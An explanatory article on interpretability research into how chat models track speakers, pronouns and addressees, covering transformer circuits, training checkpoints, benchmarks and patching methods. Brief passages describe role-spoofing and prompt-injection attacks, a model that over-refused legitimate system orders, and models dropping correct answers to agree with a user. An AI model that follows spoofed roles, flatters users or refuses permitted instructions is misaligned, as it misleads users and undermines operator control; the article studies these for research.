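# Finding the parts of a language model that address a user, and when they form in training

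## How a chat model is built, and what a checkpoint is

A chat model is a language model trained to take part in a conversation. It receives one text that contains both other people's words and its own earlier replies, and it produces the next reply. A language model without that training only continues text, so it may extend a question instead of answering it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained models, look for the internal parts behind this difference and for when those parts form during training. They disagree about whether a model has an internal marker of who wrote each message or infers the speaker from style and layout. They also disagree about whether the training that produces an assistant creates new parts or adjusts parts the model already had.

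### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols, all drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

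Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In training, the right next token is the one that follows in the text, and the loss at that position is $-\log p$ of that token. Training changes the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, in small steps that lower the loss. To generate text, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

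### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. If the input is "Ana Silva called and Ana" and each word is one token, the model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the residual stream at the final "Ana" determines the logits for the next word.

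Because the stream is a sum, each component's contribution is a separate term, and a researcher can remove one term and see how the output changes. Information also stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a component in layer 10 can use what a component in layer 3 wrote.

Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads side by side (eight in the original transformer), and these are the only components that carry information from one position to another. For one head, the standard formula is

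$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these vectors for all positions. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a similarity score for every pair of query and key, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. The mask $M$ adds zero to the scores for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity to those for later ones, so a token never draws on text that follows it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, the scores would have a variance of order $d_k$, and very large scores would push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights early in training, when that hampers learning.

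As a made-up example, suppose the query at the final "Ana" scores 4 against the key at "Silva" and 0 against the keys at the other four positions. The weight on "Silva" is then $e^4/(e^4+4)$, about 0.93, so the head's output is almost entirely the value vector from "Silva".

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the computation to separate two operations. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$

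$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head attends to, and they depend only on queries and keys. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. A plot of attention weights therefore shows where a head attends but not what it copies. A head that attends to a user's message might copy the topic, the language or the fact that a user wrote it. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they reported much less success in understanding MLP layers. A search confined to attention heads can also miss part of the mechanism, because it leaves out the MLP layers.

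### Circuits and the induction head

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, describes it as a subgraph of the model's whole computation. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B … A, it raises the probability of B.

In "Ana Silva called and Ana", the circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies some information about each token into the position after it, so the stream at "Silva" also contains the information that "Ana" came before. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Ana" has a query that matches positions preceded by "Ana", so it attends to "Silva" and copies it, raising the logit for "Silva".

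Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on memorized phrases. The researchers also claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the context grows. They examined 34 transformers and removed heads more than 50,000 times. They call the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but it is mostly correlational for large models.

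Later work supports the causal claim on a narrow task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm, so the number of heads removed doesn't by itself explain the damage.

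### From a base model to a transcript

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. A base model given only the line "What is the capital of France?" has no instruction to answer it. The model assigns probabilities to continuations based on the texts in which such lines occur. Many of those texts are quizzes, exam papers and lists of common questions, so "What is the capital of Spain?" is a plausible continuation.

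An early remedy changed the input but not the weights. Olsson and colleagues note that a suitable prompt makes an untuned transformer translate or answer questions. For conversation, the obvious prompt is a transcript with the label "User:", the question, and then the label "Assistant:" with nothing after it. In interviews and play scripts, a reply follows this kind of label, so the model is likely to continue with an answer. But unless the software stops it, a base model may go on to write the user's next line as well. The labels are also ordinary text, so anyone can type "Assistant:" inside a message.

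### The chat template

Current systems use a chat template, a fixed format that converts a conversation into one stream of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and an ordinary word right after the opening marker names the sender. Only the template can insert the special tokens. If a user types the same characters, the software splits them into ordinary text tokens.

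Suppose a user types "I'm Ana. What's your name?" The template produces an opening marker, the word "user", Ana's text and a closing marker. It then adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", which end the input. The model generates its reply token by token, and the software stops it when it produces a closing marker. When Ana writes again, the software sends the whole conversation again with her new message at the end.

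The tokens that name the sender are called the role tag. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five roles: system (the operator's instructions), user, assistant, the model's private reasoning, and tool (material that a program has fetched, such as web pages). In a chat model's input, a few tokens therefore mark who is speaking, and they may be thousands of positions before the current one.

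A small circuit could recover that fact much as an induction head recovers "Silva". Edelman and colleagues constructed one by hand, with two layers and one head in each. The first head attends to the preceding token, so the stream at each role word records whether an opening marker stands directly before it. The second head then looks for such role words. Simplified, its score for position $j$ is

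$$S_j=\kappa j+\beta\,(n_j+s_j)$$

where $n_j$ is 1 if the token is "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ is close to 1 if an opening marker comes just before. The term $\kappa j$ favours recent positions. A role word right after a marker gets about $2\beta$ from the bracket, while the word "user" in the middle of a sentence gets only $\beta$. With $\beta=2\kappa T$, where $T$ is the greatest length of the stream, no advantage in recency can make up that gap. Among the properly marked role words the latest wins. The label on the model's own reply has $n_j=0$, so the head passes over it and retrieves the role of whoever wrote the message before.

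The construction proves that a transformer can track roles exactly with a very simple mechanism. It isn't evidence that training finds this solution. Edelman and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both report that real models can misidentify the speaker because of style or imitated layout.

### The stages of training

Post-training is the work that turns a base model into an assistant. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, shows the usual order with unusual openness. According to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the base model went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage with long documents. Three stages of post-training followed:

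- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example conversations.
- Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. The method here, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward, for instance because a program has confirmed the answer to a mathematics problem.

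For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

In SFT the loss usually counts only the assistant's tokens:

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

with $m_t=1$ inside assistant messages and 0 elsewhere. The model still processes the user's text, and the training signal still reaches the weights that process it, because the reply depends on them. But training at this stage never asks for a prediction of what a user will write. If fine-tuning creates or strengthens a part that registers the speaker, it does so because that part improves the assistant's replies.

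Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. This complicates the dispute over what post-training adds, because a conversational circuit in the finished base model might come from these assistant-like examples rather than from ordinary text. A fair test would also include the last checkpoint before midtraining.

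### Checkpoints and the models that release them

That test is possible because developers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, can be run like a finished model. A researcher can give the same input to fifty checkpoints and see when a given head starts to affect the output. Most companies publish only their final models, so this research depends on a few model families with public checkpoints.

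The research group EleutherAI made the Pythia suite for such comparisons. Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts 154 checkpoints for each model size. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses 34 of them for one model and describes their spacing as logarithmic up to step 1,000 and even after that. For Ai2's newer models, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) names the pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the post-training releases downloaded for the study in autumn 2026.

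| Series | Pretraining checkpoints | Post-training releases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Random weights to 300 billion tokens | None | Xu |
| OLMo 2, 1B | Step 0 to 4 trillion tokens, then second-stage branches | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, final | *Who Put the I in AI?*; *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| Olmo 3, 7B | Step 0 to step 1,413,814 | SFT, DPO, final | *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*; *Answering in the User's Variety* |
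| Tülu 3, 8B | None (built on Meta's Llama 3.1) | SFT, DPO, final | *Answering in the User's Variety* |

Ettinger and colleagues also class Apertus and Marin as fully open families that allow the study of intermediate stages.

If part of a model is already present in the first public checkpoint, researchers can't tell exactly when it formed. Xu points out that OLMo 1B, an older model, has no checkpoint earlier than 2 billion tokens, and OLMoE, a related model, has none earlier than 20 billion. OLMo 2 1B and Olmo 3 don't have this gap because their checkpoints start from step 0.

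Post-training is harder to follow closely. Ettinger and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 release as covering every stage and checkpoint, but studies tend to use one checkpoint per stage. *Who Put the I in AI?* compares 32 base checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B with one each for SFT, DPO and the final model. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints, with a base, an SFT and an aligned checkpoint from each model family. A single checkpoint per stage can show that a part of the model changed during SFT, but not whether it changed in the first hundred steps or the last hundred.

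The newest series is Olmicro, five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented them on 30 November 2026, together with intermediate checkpoints and training code. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports 1,707 checkpoints. The models are small enough for modest hardware, but only one layer in five uses full attention. The other four are recurrent layers, which carry information forward in a running state. Methods designed for ordinary attention heads do not transfer directly to these recurrent layers.

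## Turning "addressing a user" into behaviour that can be measured

Researchers can use saved checkpoints to run the same input through a model at different stages of training, but comparing the results is useful only if the behaviour is clearly defined and scored. "Addressing a user" is too broad to score as one behaviour. To answer Ana's question, a chat model has to distinguish her messages from its own, identify whom "my" and "your" refer to, produce an answer instead of another question, and stop when the answer is complete. In a group conversation, it also has to identify whether Ana was addressing it at all. A model can do some of these things and fail at others, so they may depend on different internal parts.

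### The component behaviours

| Behaviour | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Telling whose message is whose | Put one text in an assistant message, then in a user message, and ask who wrote it | Rate of the answer "you" for the assistant message, minus the rate for the user message |
| Resolving "I" and "you" | Change "my" to "your" in a question with two possible names as answers | Logit difference between the names |
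| Replying instead of continuing | Give a bare question | Share of sampled outputs that answer it |
| Judging whether a remark is meant for the model | Mix remarks to the model with remarks to other people | Response rate for each kind of remark |
| Ending the turn | Compare a complete reply with the same reply cut short | Probability of the closing marker at each point |

The simplest test of authorship is a direct question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and asked the model who had written it. Text in an assistant message counts as the model's own, whether or not the model generated it. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the answer "you" had a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and no more than 0.07 when it was in a user or system message. The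 researchers also devised a number-guessing game that tests authorship without asking about it. The writer of a message says they have chosen the secret number, so the model should reply "Go ahead" if the message is its own and make a guess if it is the user's. Two models that passed the direct test did not distinguish these cases in the game, which shows that a model can name the author correctly without acting on that information.

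Linguists call words such as "I", "you" and "here" indexicals, because their reference depends on who is speaking, to whom and where. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 400 multiple-choice questions per word. When a narrator says "Peter says that I am smart", "I" means the narrator, even if the background story describes Peter as arrogant. The researchers varied the story so that it sometimes suggested the wrong person. The models averaged 99% on unquoted "I". They did clearly worse on "you", where their answers tended to follow the story instead of the grammar. A part of a model that handles "I" may therefore do little for "you", so a test should score the two words separately.

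The role tag doesn't always identify who "I" refers to. *Voices as Handles* (2026) describes a benchmark with questions such as "What hobbies did I practice?", where several users have reported hobbies and the answer depends on which of them is asking. An ordinary chat template would give them all the same "user" tag.

Replying and ending the turn are easier to score. After "What is the capital of France?", a researcher can sample a hundred outputs and count how many give an answer and how many add another quiz question. For the end of a turn, the researcher can compare the probability of the closing marker after "My name is Ben." and after "My name is". It should be high after the full sentence and close to zero after the fragment. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) uses a related label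 for human meetings. It marks an utterance as a "hold" if the same person also makes the next one and as a "shift" otherwise. In its ten meetings, 36% of utterances were holds. A chat model can't hold the turn in this way, because the software passes the turn to the user as soon as the closing marker appears.

### The exchange between Ana and Ben

One short conversation can test pronouns and authorship together. The user says "My name is Ana", and the assistant says "My name is Ben". The user then asks either "What is my name?" or "What is your name?" The right answer is Ana to the question with "my" and Ben to the question with "your". An instruction to reply with the name alone makes the names compete for the first token of the reply. The score is their logit difference at that point:

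$$D=z_{\text{Ana}}-z_{\text{Ben}}=\log\frac{p(\text{Ana})}{p(\text{Ben})}$$

The equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. If $D=3$, Ana is about 20 times as likely as Ben under the model, whatever probabilities it assigns to the rest of the vocabulary.

A model might prefer one name for reasons that have nothing to do with the question, for example because Ana is more common in its training data. Asking both questions separates this bias from the effect of the pronoun. If $b$ is the bias towards Ana and $e$ the effect of the pronoun, then

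$$D_{\text{my}}=b+e,\qquad D_{\text{your}}=b-e,\qquad e=\frac{D_{\text{my}}-D_{\text{your}}}{2}$$

If the scores are 3 for "my" and −1 for "your", the bias is 1 and the effect of the pronoun is 2. A model that always answered "Ana" would have a positive $D_{\text{my}}$ but an $e$ of zero.

Because both introductions begin "My name is", an induction head can't pick out the right name just by matching that phrase. But a model could still learn to pair "my" with the earlier name and "your" with the later one. To test for this, the researcher swaps the role labels of the two introductions and leaves the words unchanged. The assistant now says "My name is Ana", the user says "My name is Ben", and the right answer to "What is my name?" becomes Ben. This puts two user messages in a row, which some chat templates don't allow, but a plain transcript can include them.

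When "my" and "your" are each a single token, the two versions also have the same length, so researchers can swap internal states between them position by position, a method called activation patching.

### Two comparison tasks

A head that affects $D$ might be specific to conversation, or it might do something more general that conversation also needs. Two other tasks that use the same names help distinguish these possibilities.

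One presents the same exchange as quoted speech in a story. A guest says "My name is Ana", a host says "My name is Ben", the guest asks "What is my name?", and the host answers with a name. Direct quotation shifts "I" from the narrator to the person quoted, as Oğuz and colleagues explain, so the right answers are the same as in the chat. But neither character is the model or its user. If a head matters as much here as in the chat, it probably tracks speakers in any written dialogue. Part of this tracking may rely on a still more general ability to link names to facts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies how models do this in prompts without speakers, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"

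In the other task, the model has to complete a plain sentence by copying a name, as in "After Ana and Ben reached the shop, Ana gave a drink to". The next word should be Ben, and it becomes Ana if the second "Ana" changes to "Ben". Interpretability researchers call this indirect object identification and have studied it many times. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes prompts in which changing the repeated name flips the answer. The test sentence has no speaker, pronoun or question, so a head that matters for this task probably helps to retrieve names in general.

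| Removing a head lowers the score in | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Chat, story and name copying | The head retrieves names |
| Chat and story | The head tracks who is speaking in any dialogue |
| Chat only | The head may depend on the user and assistant roles, or only on the template's formatting |

These readings assume that the intact model can do all three tasks. Quoted speech is a particular risk because, in tests by Oğuz and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right person for a quoted "I" only 17% of the time when the background story pointed to the narrator. Removing a head can't show an effect on a task the model already fails. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so it makes more sense to compare the proportion of each score lost. If removing a head cuts the effect of the pronoun from 2 to 0.5 in the chat and from 4 to 3 in the story, the losses are 75% and 25%.

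### Why the text has to stay fixed

In real conversations, messages with different roles also differ in style and position. Users tend to write short, untidy questions and assistants long, orderly answers. The system message comes first, and each role has its own tags. A part of the model that responds to tidy prose would therefore appear to respond to the assistant role. Ye and colleagues call tags and style "perfectly correlated" in labelled conversations, so a classifier trained on those conversations could score well without using the tags. To separate the two, they placed identical passages of ordinary web text under each of the five role tags.

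Position can mislead in the same way. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to carry out the task in the system message and treat the user's message only as material for it. On simple attacks, the model appeared to have learned this. But when they put harmless general instructions before the task, accuracy on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. The model also became less likely to follow the task when they kept the words the same and changed only the position numbers it receives with its tokens, to place the task further from the start. The model had learned to obey whatever came first, which in training was always the system's task.

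The same team showed that a good score can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data that trains a model to rank system instructions above user requests, then tested it with an added order to ignore the system's constraints. The model refused 99.8% of requests when the order came from the user, which looks like respect for roles, but it also refused 99.2% when the order came from the system, which had the authority to give it.

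A fixed-text test avoids these errors, but it can show only that the role tag has an effect when style gives no hint of the role. It can't measure how much the tag matters in an ordinary chat, where style and position suggest the same role as the tag, or in an attack, where they suggest a different one.

### Why base models need a transcript

A base model may have had no training on the special tokens of a chat template, so failure in that format is weak evidence about its abilities. Researchers can instead use a plain transcript with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". In this format, the assistant's turn ends when the model starts a new line with "User:", so the score uses that label in place of the closing marker.

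Changing the format also creates a confound. If a base model scores 1 on a transcript and the finished chat model scores 4 in its template, either post-training or the template could explain the gain. The chat model must therefore be tested on the transcript too. Any difference between the two models' scores on the same transcript comes from the weights, and any difference between the chat model's transcript and template scores comes from the format. A base model that fails with "User:" and "Assistant:" may succeed with "Guest:" and "Host:", so a negative result requires testing more than one layout.

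For a base model, the transcript is also very similar to the story. In both, the model predicts what a character will say next, and nothing in training has tied the label "Assistant" to the model. A high score before post-training therefore shows that the model can follow a dialogue, but not whether it treats the user's words as addressed to it.

### Remarks meant for someone else

The exchange with Ben can't test whether a model recognises that a remark is meant for it, because with only two participants, everything Ana says is meant for the assistant. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) studies this in simulated virtual rooms with two people and an AI agent. The 1,200 turns include 240 clearly meant for the agent and 640 clearly meant for the other person. Qwen3.6 judged 99.5% of these 880 turns correctly, and Mistral Small 3.2 judged 98.6% correctly.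 Nemotron 3 answered every turn meant for it, but also 61.9% of those meant for the other person, such as a remark that began "Fair enough, Robin".

That works out at about 55% accuracy for Nemotron 3, while a program that never spoke would have scored 73%. One accuracy figure can therefore mislead, and it is better to report two error rates. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, define them as

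$$\text{FIR}=\frac{\text{wrong replies}}{\text{turns that call for silence}},\qquad \text{MIR}=\frac{\text{missed replies}}{\text{turns that call for a reply}}$$

On the clear turns, Nemotron 3 has a false interruption rate (FIR) of 0.619 and a missed intervention rate (MIR) of zero.

Many of the clear turns were easy because they contained a name or an obvious request. The other 320 were ambiguous by design, and four human annotators who saw a sample of them as text did no better than chance. Adding the direction of the speaker's gaze to the prompt raised Qwen3.6's score from 56% to 99.5% when the speaker was looking at the intended listener, and lowered it from 55% to 9.2% when the speaker was looking at the other party. A warning that gaze could mislead raised the lower score only to 15%. When the wording of the turn didn't help, the model mostly relied on a phrase such as "looking at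 you". Its high score on the helpful cases is therefore weak evidence that it can weigh that phrase against other cues.

Being addressed also differs from having something worth saying. In the synthetic group chats of Nama and colleagues, an agent should sometimes speak unasked, and in 86% of the turns where it should speak, nobody has addressed it by name. That share is not evidence about human groups, because the prompt that generated the chats discouraged direct address. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B spoke on 73% of the turns that called for silence, while Qwen3-8B never spoke. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real group chats and asked the participants when they would have welcomed a given message. Models that had to decide as the chat unfolded spoke before any participant would have welcomed the message in 46% of cases. A head that raises the chance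 of speaking could affect results like these without carrying any information about whom a remark is for.

### Address in degrees

Natural conversation contains fewer clear cases. In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) labelled 387 turns from three-person discussions in Japanese, only 75 of which explicitly addressed one person. GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.9%, barely above the 80.6% it would have scored by always answering "nobody in particular", and it identified the right person in only nine of the 75. GPT-4o is an old model now, but people also disagree about who is being addressed. Fukuda and colleagues report only moderate agreement (0.45 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect) among the trained annotators of a widely used set of meeting recordings.

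Mori, Inoue and colleagues argue in *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) that some of this disagreement reflects the nature of address itself. In one example, C asks what the group was supposed to do in Tokyo, B asks whether there was anything they were supposed to do, and A looks at C and says "Shopping". Two annotators chose C as the addressee. The third chose everyone, which makes sense because the answer also settles B's question.

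Their statistical model gives each turn a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, for how strongly it addresses each of the two listeners. A remark to one listener alone corresponds to $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, a remark to both to $(1,1)$, and talking to oneself to $(0,0)$. The probability that annotator $j$ chooses label $c$ is

$$P(c)=\text{softmax}_c\left[\alpha_{jc}-\lambda_c\lVert\theta-v_c\rVert^2\right]$$

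where $v_c$ is the label's own point, $\alpha_{jc}$ is the annotator's general liking for that label, and $\lambda_c$ sets how quickly the label becomes unlikely with distance. These graded values predicted the next speaker, the listeners' gaze and their short responses ("uh-huh") better than a yes/no label did, though for short responses the gain was small. The evidence for true degrees is suggestive only. A majority vote throws away the third annotator's opinion, so a graded score may do better partly because it keeps more information.

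In work on model internals, a yes/no label is safest for clear cases, where a remark names either the model or someone else. A researcher who finds a candidate head using these cases can then test it on less clear turns, like A's "Shopping". If the head's output on those turns falls between its values for the two kinds of clear case, a classifier with only two labels would count a real signal as error.

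## Methods that tie attention heads to a behaviour

Once a behaviour has a score, such as the logit difference between "Ana" and "Ben", a researcher can measure how much one attention head contributes to it. The cheapest methods examine a normal run of the model and suggest candidates. Stronger methods change a head's output and measure the effect on the score. For a model with $H$ heads and one pair of prompts, the costs are roughly these:

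| Method | What the researcher measures | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Which positions the head attends to | 1 |
| Direct logit attribution | What the head's output adds directly to the score | 1 |
| Zero or mean ablation | Change in the score without the head's normal output | 1, plus $H$ |
| Activation patching | Change in the score with the head's output from another prompt | 2, plus $H$ |
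| Path patching | The same change, along one route through the model | 2, plus at least $H$ for every receiving component |
| Gradient approximation | An estimate of the patching effect for all heads at once | 2, plus one backward pass |

The compute needed also multiplies with the number of prompts, which often runs to hundreds. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combined several of these methods to trace a whole circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads. The circuit performs indirect object identification, the name-copying task in which Ana gives Ben a drink. Current models are much larger, and even Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.

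### Reading attention patterns

Suppose a user gives the name Ana and later asks "What is my name?", and after the question a head puts 90% of its attention on "Ana". The head might be retrieving the user's name, attending to whichever name came first, or attending to the name the model is already about to produce. The attention plot looks the same in all three cases. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how early researchers took such patterns as explanations, such as heads that linked "her" to "lawyer". It argues that a pattern can suggest a hypothesis, but that establishing a cause requires an intervention.

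Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why a chat model abandons a correct answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". They found heads that attend to the letter B. But B also labels one of the answer options, so a head may attend to it only because the model is about to choose that option. They therefore use the attention rate to describe the heads and base their causal claims on interventions.

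Ranking heads by attention can also select the wrong ones. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, played recordings of six speakers to audio language models and asked what one of the speakers talked about. Let $a_{st}$ be the share of a head's attention that falls on speaker $t$ when the question is about speaker $s$. Das compared two measures:

$$\text{mass}=\frac16\sum_s a_{ss},\qquad \text{selectivity}=\frac16\sum_s\frac{a_{ss}}{\sum_t a_{st}}$$

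A head that puts only 2% of its attention on the audio, but all of that on the right speaker, has a mass of 0.02 and a selectivity of 1. In one model, Ultravox, only four heads ranked in the top hundred on both measures. When Das forced the selective heads to attend to a chosen speaker, the model described that speaker in 99.0% of trials, compared with 1.7% for the high-mass heads. Ultravox is the extreme case, and in five other comparisons the high-mass heads did better than random ones. The two sets in Ultravox also lie about seventeen layers apart, so depth may explain part of the gap.

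In a chat model, a head's attention to the user's tokens does not show that the head represents the user. When most of the prompt is user text, a head that searches any text for relevant sentences will attend to the same tokens. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that adding the chat template moved attention from the user's tokens to the assistant's. In each layer, they took the head that attended most to user tokens and increased that attention. Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall of a sentence hidden in a long text rose from 0.921 to 0.938, compared with 0.958 without the template. The gain is small, and they chose the size of the increase in attention using the same task.

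### Direct logit attribution

Because the residual stream is a sum, the final score also splits into one term per component. Let $u_w$ be the vector that the output layer multiplies with the stream to get the logit of token $w$. A head with output $h_T$ at the last position $T$ then contributes

$$d=(u_{\text{Ana}}-u_{\text{Ben}})\cdot h_T=\sum_j A_{Tj}\,(u_{\text{Ana}}-u_{\text{Ben}})\cdot W_OW_Vx_j$$

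The second form divides the contribution among the positions the head attends to. For instance, it can show that the support for "Ana" came from the position of the name, not the position of the role tag.

In an example with invented numbers, the exchange between Ana and Ben gives a score $D$ of +4 after "What is my name?" and −4 after "What is your name?" One head contributes +3 to the first score and −3 to the second, and all other components together contribute the remaining +1 and −1.

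The calculation usually ignores or approximates the rescaling of the stream just before the output layer. More seriously, it counts only what a head writes directly into the output. If an earlier head finds the pronoun and passes it to the head that copies the name, the earlier head's direct contribution may be zero even though the answer depends on it. The method therefore favours late layers and works best as an initial screen. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), a study of how models infer a task from examples, uses it to help pick candidate heads, then intervenes on each head to test whether it supports or suppresses the right answer.

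### Ablation and backup heads

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero and lets the rest of the model run. In the invented example, the score after "my" falls from 4 to 1.

However, setting a head's output to zero can do damage that has nothing to do with names, because later layers may depend on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps whatever is the same in all those prompts and removes whatever varies. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, since an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. For Ana and Ben, the reference prompts would have to include both "my" and "your", because an average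 over "my" questions alone would keep the pronoun information.

Removing heads can also have little effect because other heads compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that normally copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied it instead. Of the eight backup heads with the strongest effect after the removal, four had closely resembled the name movers beforehand, and the other four had copied both names or mainly the wrong one.

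Suppose a backup supplies 2 of the 3 points that Ana's score would otherwise lose. The score then falls only from 4 to 3, so ablation measures just a third of the head's direct contribution. A researcher can notice the gap by comparing the drop with the direct contribution, or can remove several heads together, which works only if the backups are among them. Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, but they didn't test this.

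### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from a matching prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the patch as a third run of the model, after one normal run on each prompt. Here the researcher runs "What is my name?" and stores the head's output, then runs "What is your name?" and records the score. The third run repeats the second with the stored output in place. If the patch moves the score from −4 to +2, again an invented number, the head recovers three quarters of the difference:

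$$R=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{your}}}{D_{\text{my}}-D_{\text{your}}}=\frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=\frac{2+4}{8}=0.75$$

An $R$ of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an $R$ of 1 means the score matches the "my" run. $R$ can also fall outside this range. Here the patch changes the head's direct contribution from −3 to +3, which accounts for all six points of the shift. A shift larger than six would mean the head also acts through later components.

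Recoveries for different heads don't have to add up to one. Suppose an earlier head finds the pronoun and so determines which name the copying head attends to. Patching the earlier head could also move the score from −4 to +2, giving both heads an $R$ of 0.75, because they are two steps in one causal chain.

Gupta and colleagues used this method on chat models. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output for the same question without the misleading remark. They then patched the eight most effective heads together. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching these heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers in a test set, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread across more heads.

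If the two prompts used in patching differ in length or word order as well as in the pronoun, heads that track position will also have an effect. Even with good pairs, a head can get a high patching score by tracking position or simply copying. To account for this, *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026), which looked for heads that carry emotional cues in dialogue, ranked its candidates again by how much they attend to content words. For Ana and Ben, the story and the name-copying task help to rule out such general explanations.

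### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, both direct and through later heads. Path patching changes the head's output along only one route, such as the one to the logits or to the query of one later head. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace a model's answer back through the heads that contribute to it.

A typical prompt began "When Mary and John went to the store" and ended "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small preferred the right name, here Mary, in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Each patch replaced an activation with one from a sentence that had the same structure but three unrelated names.

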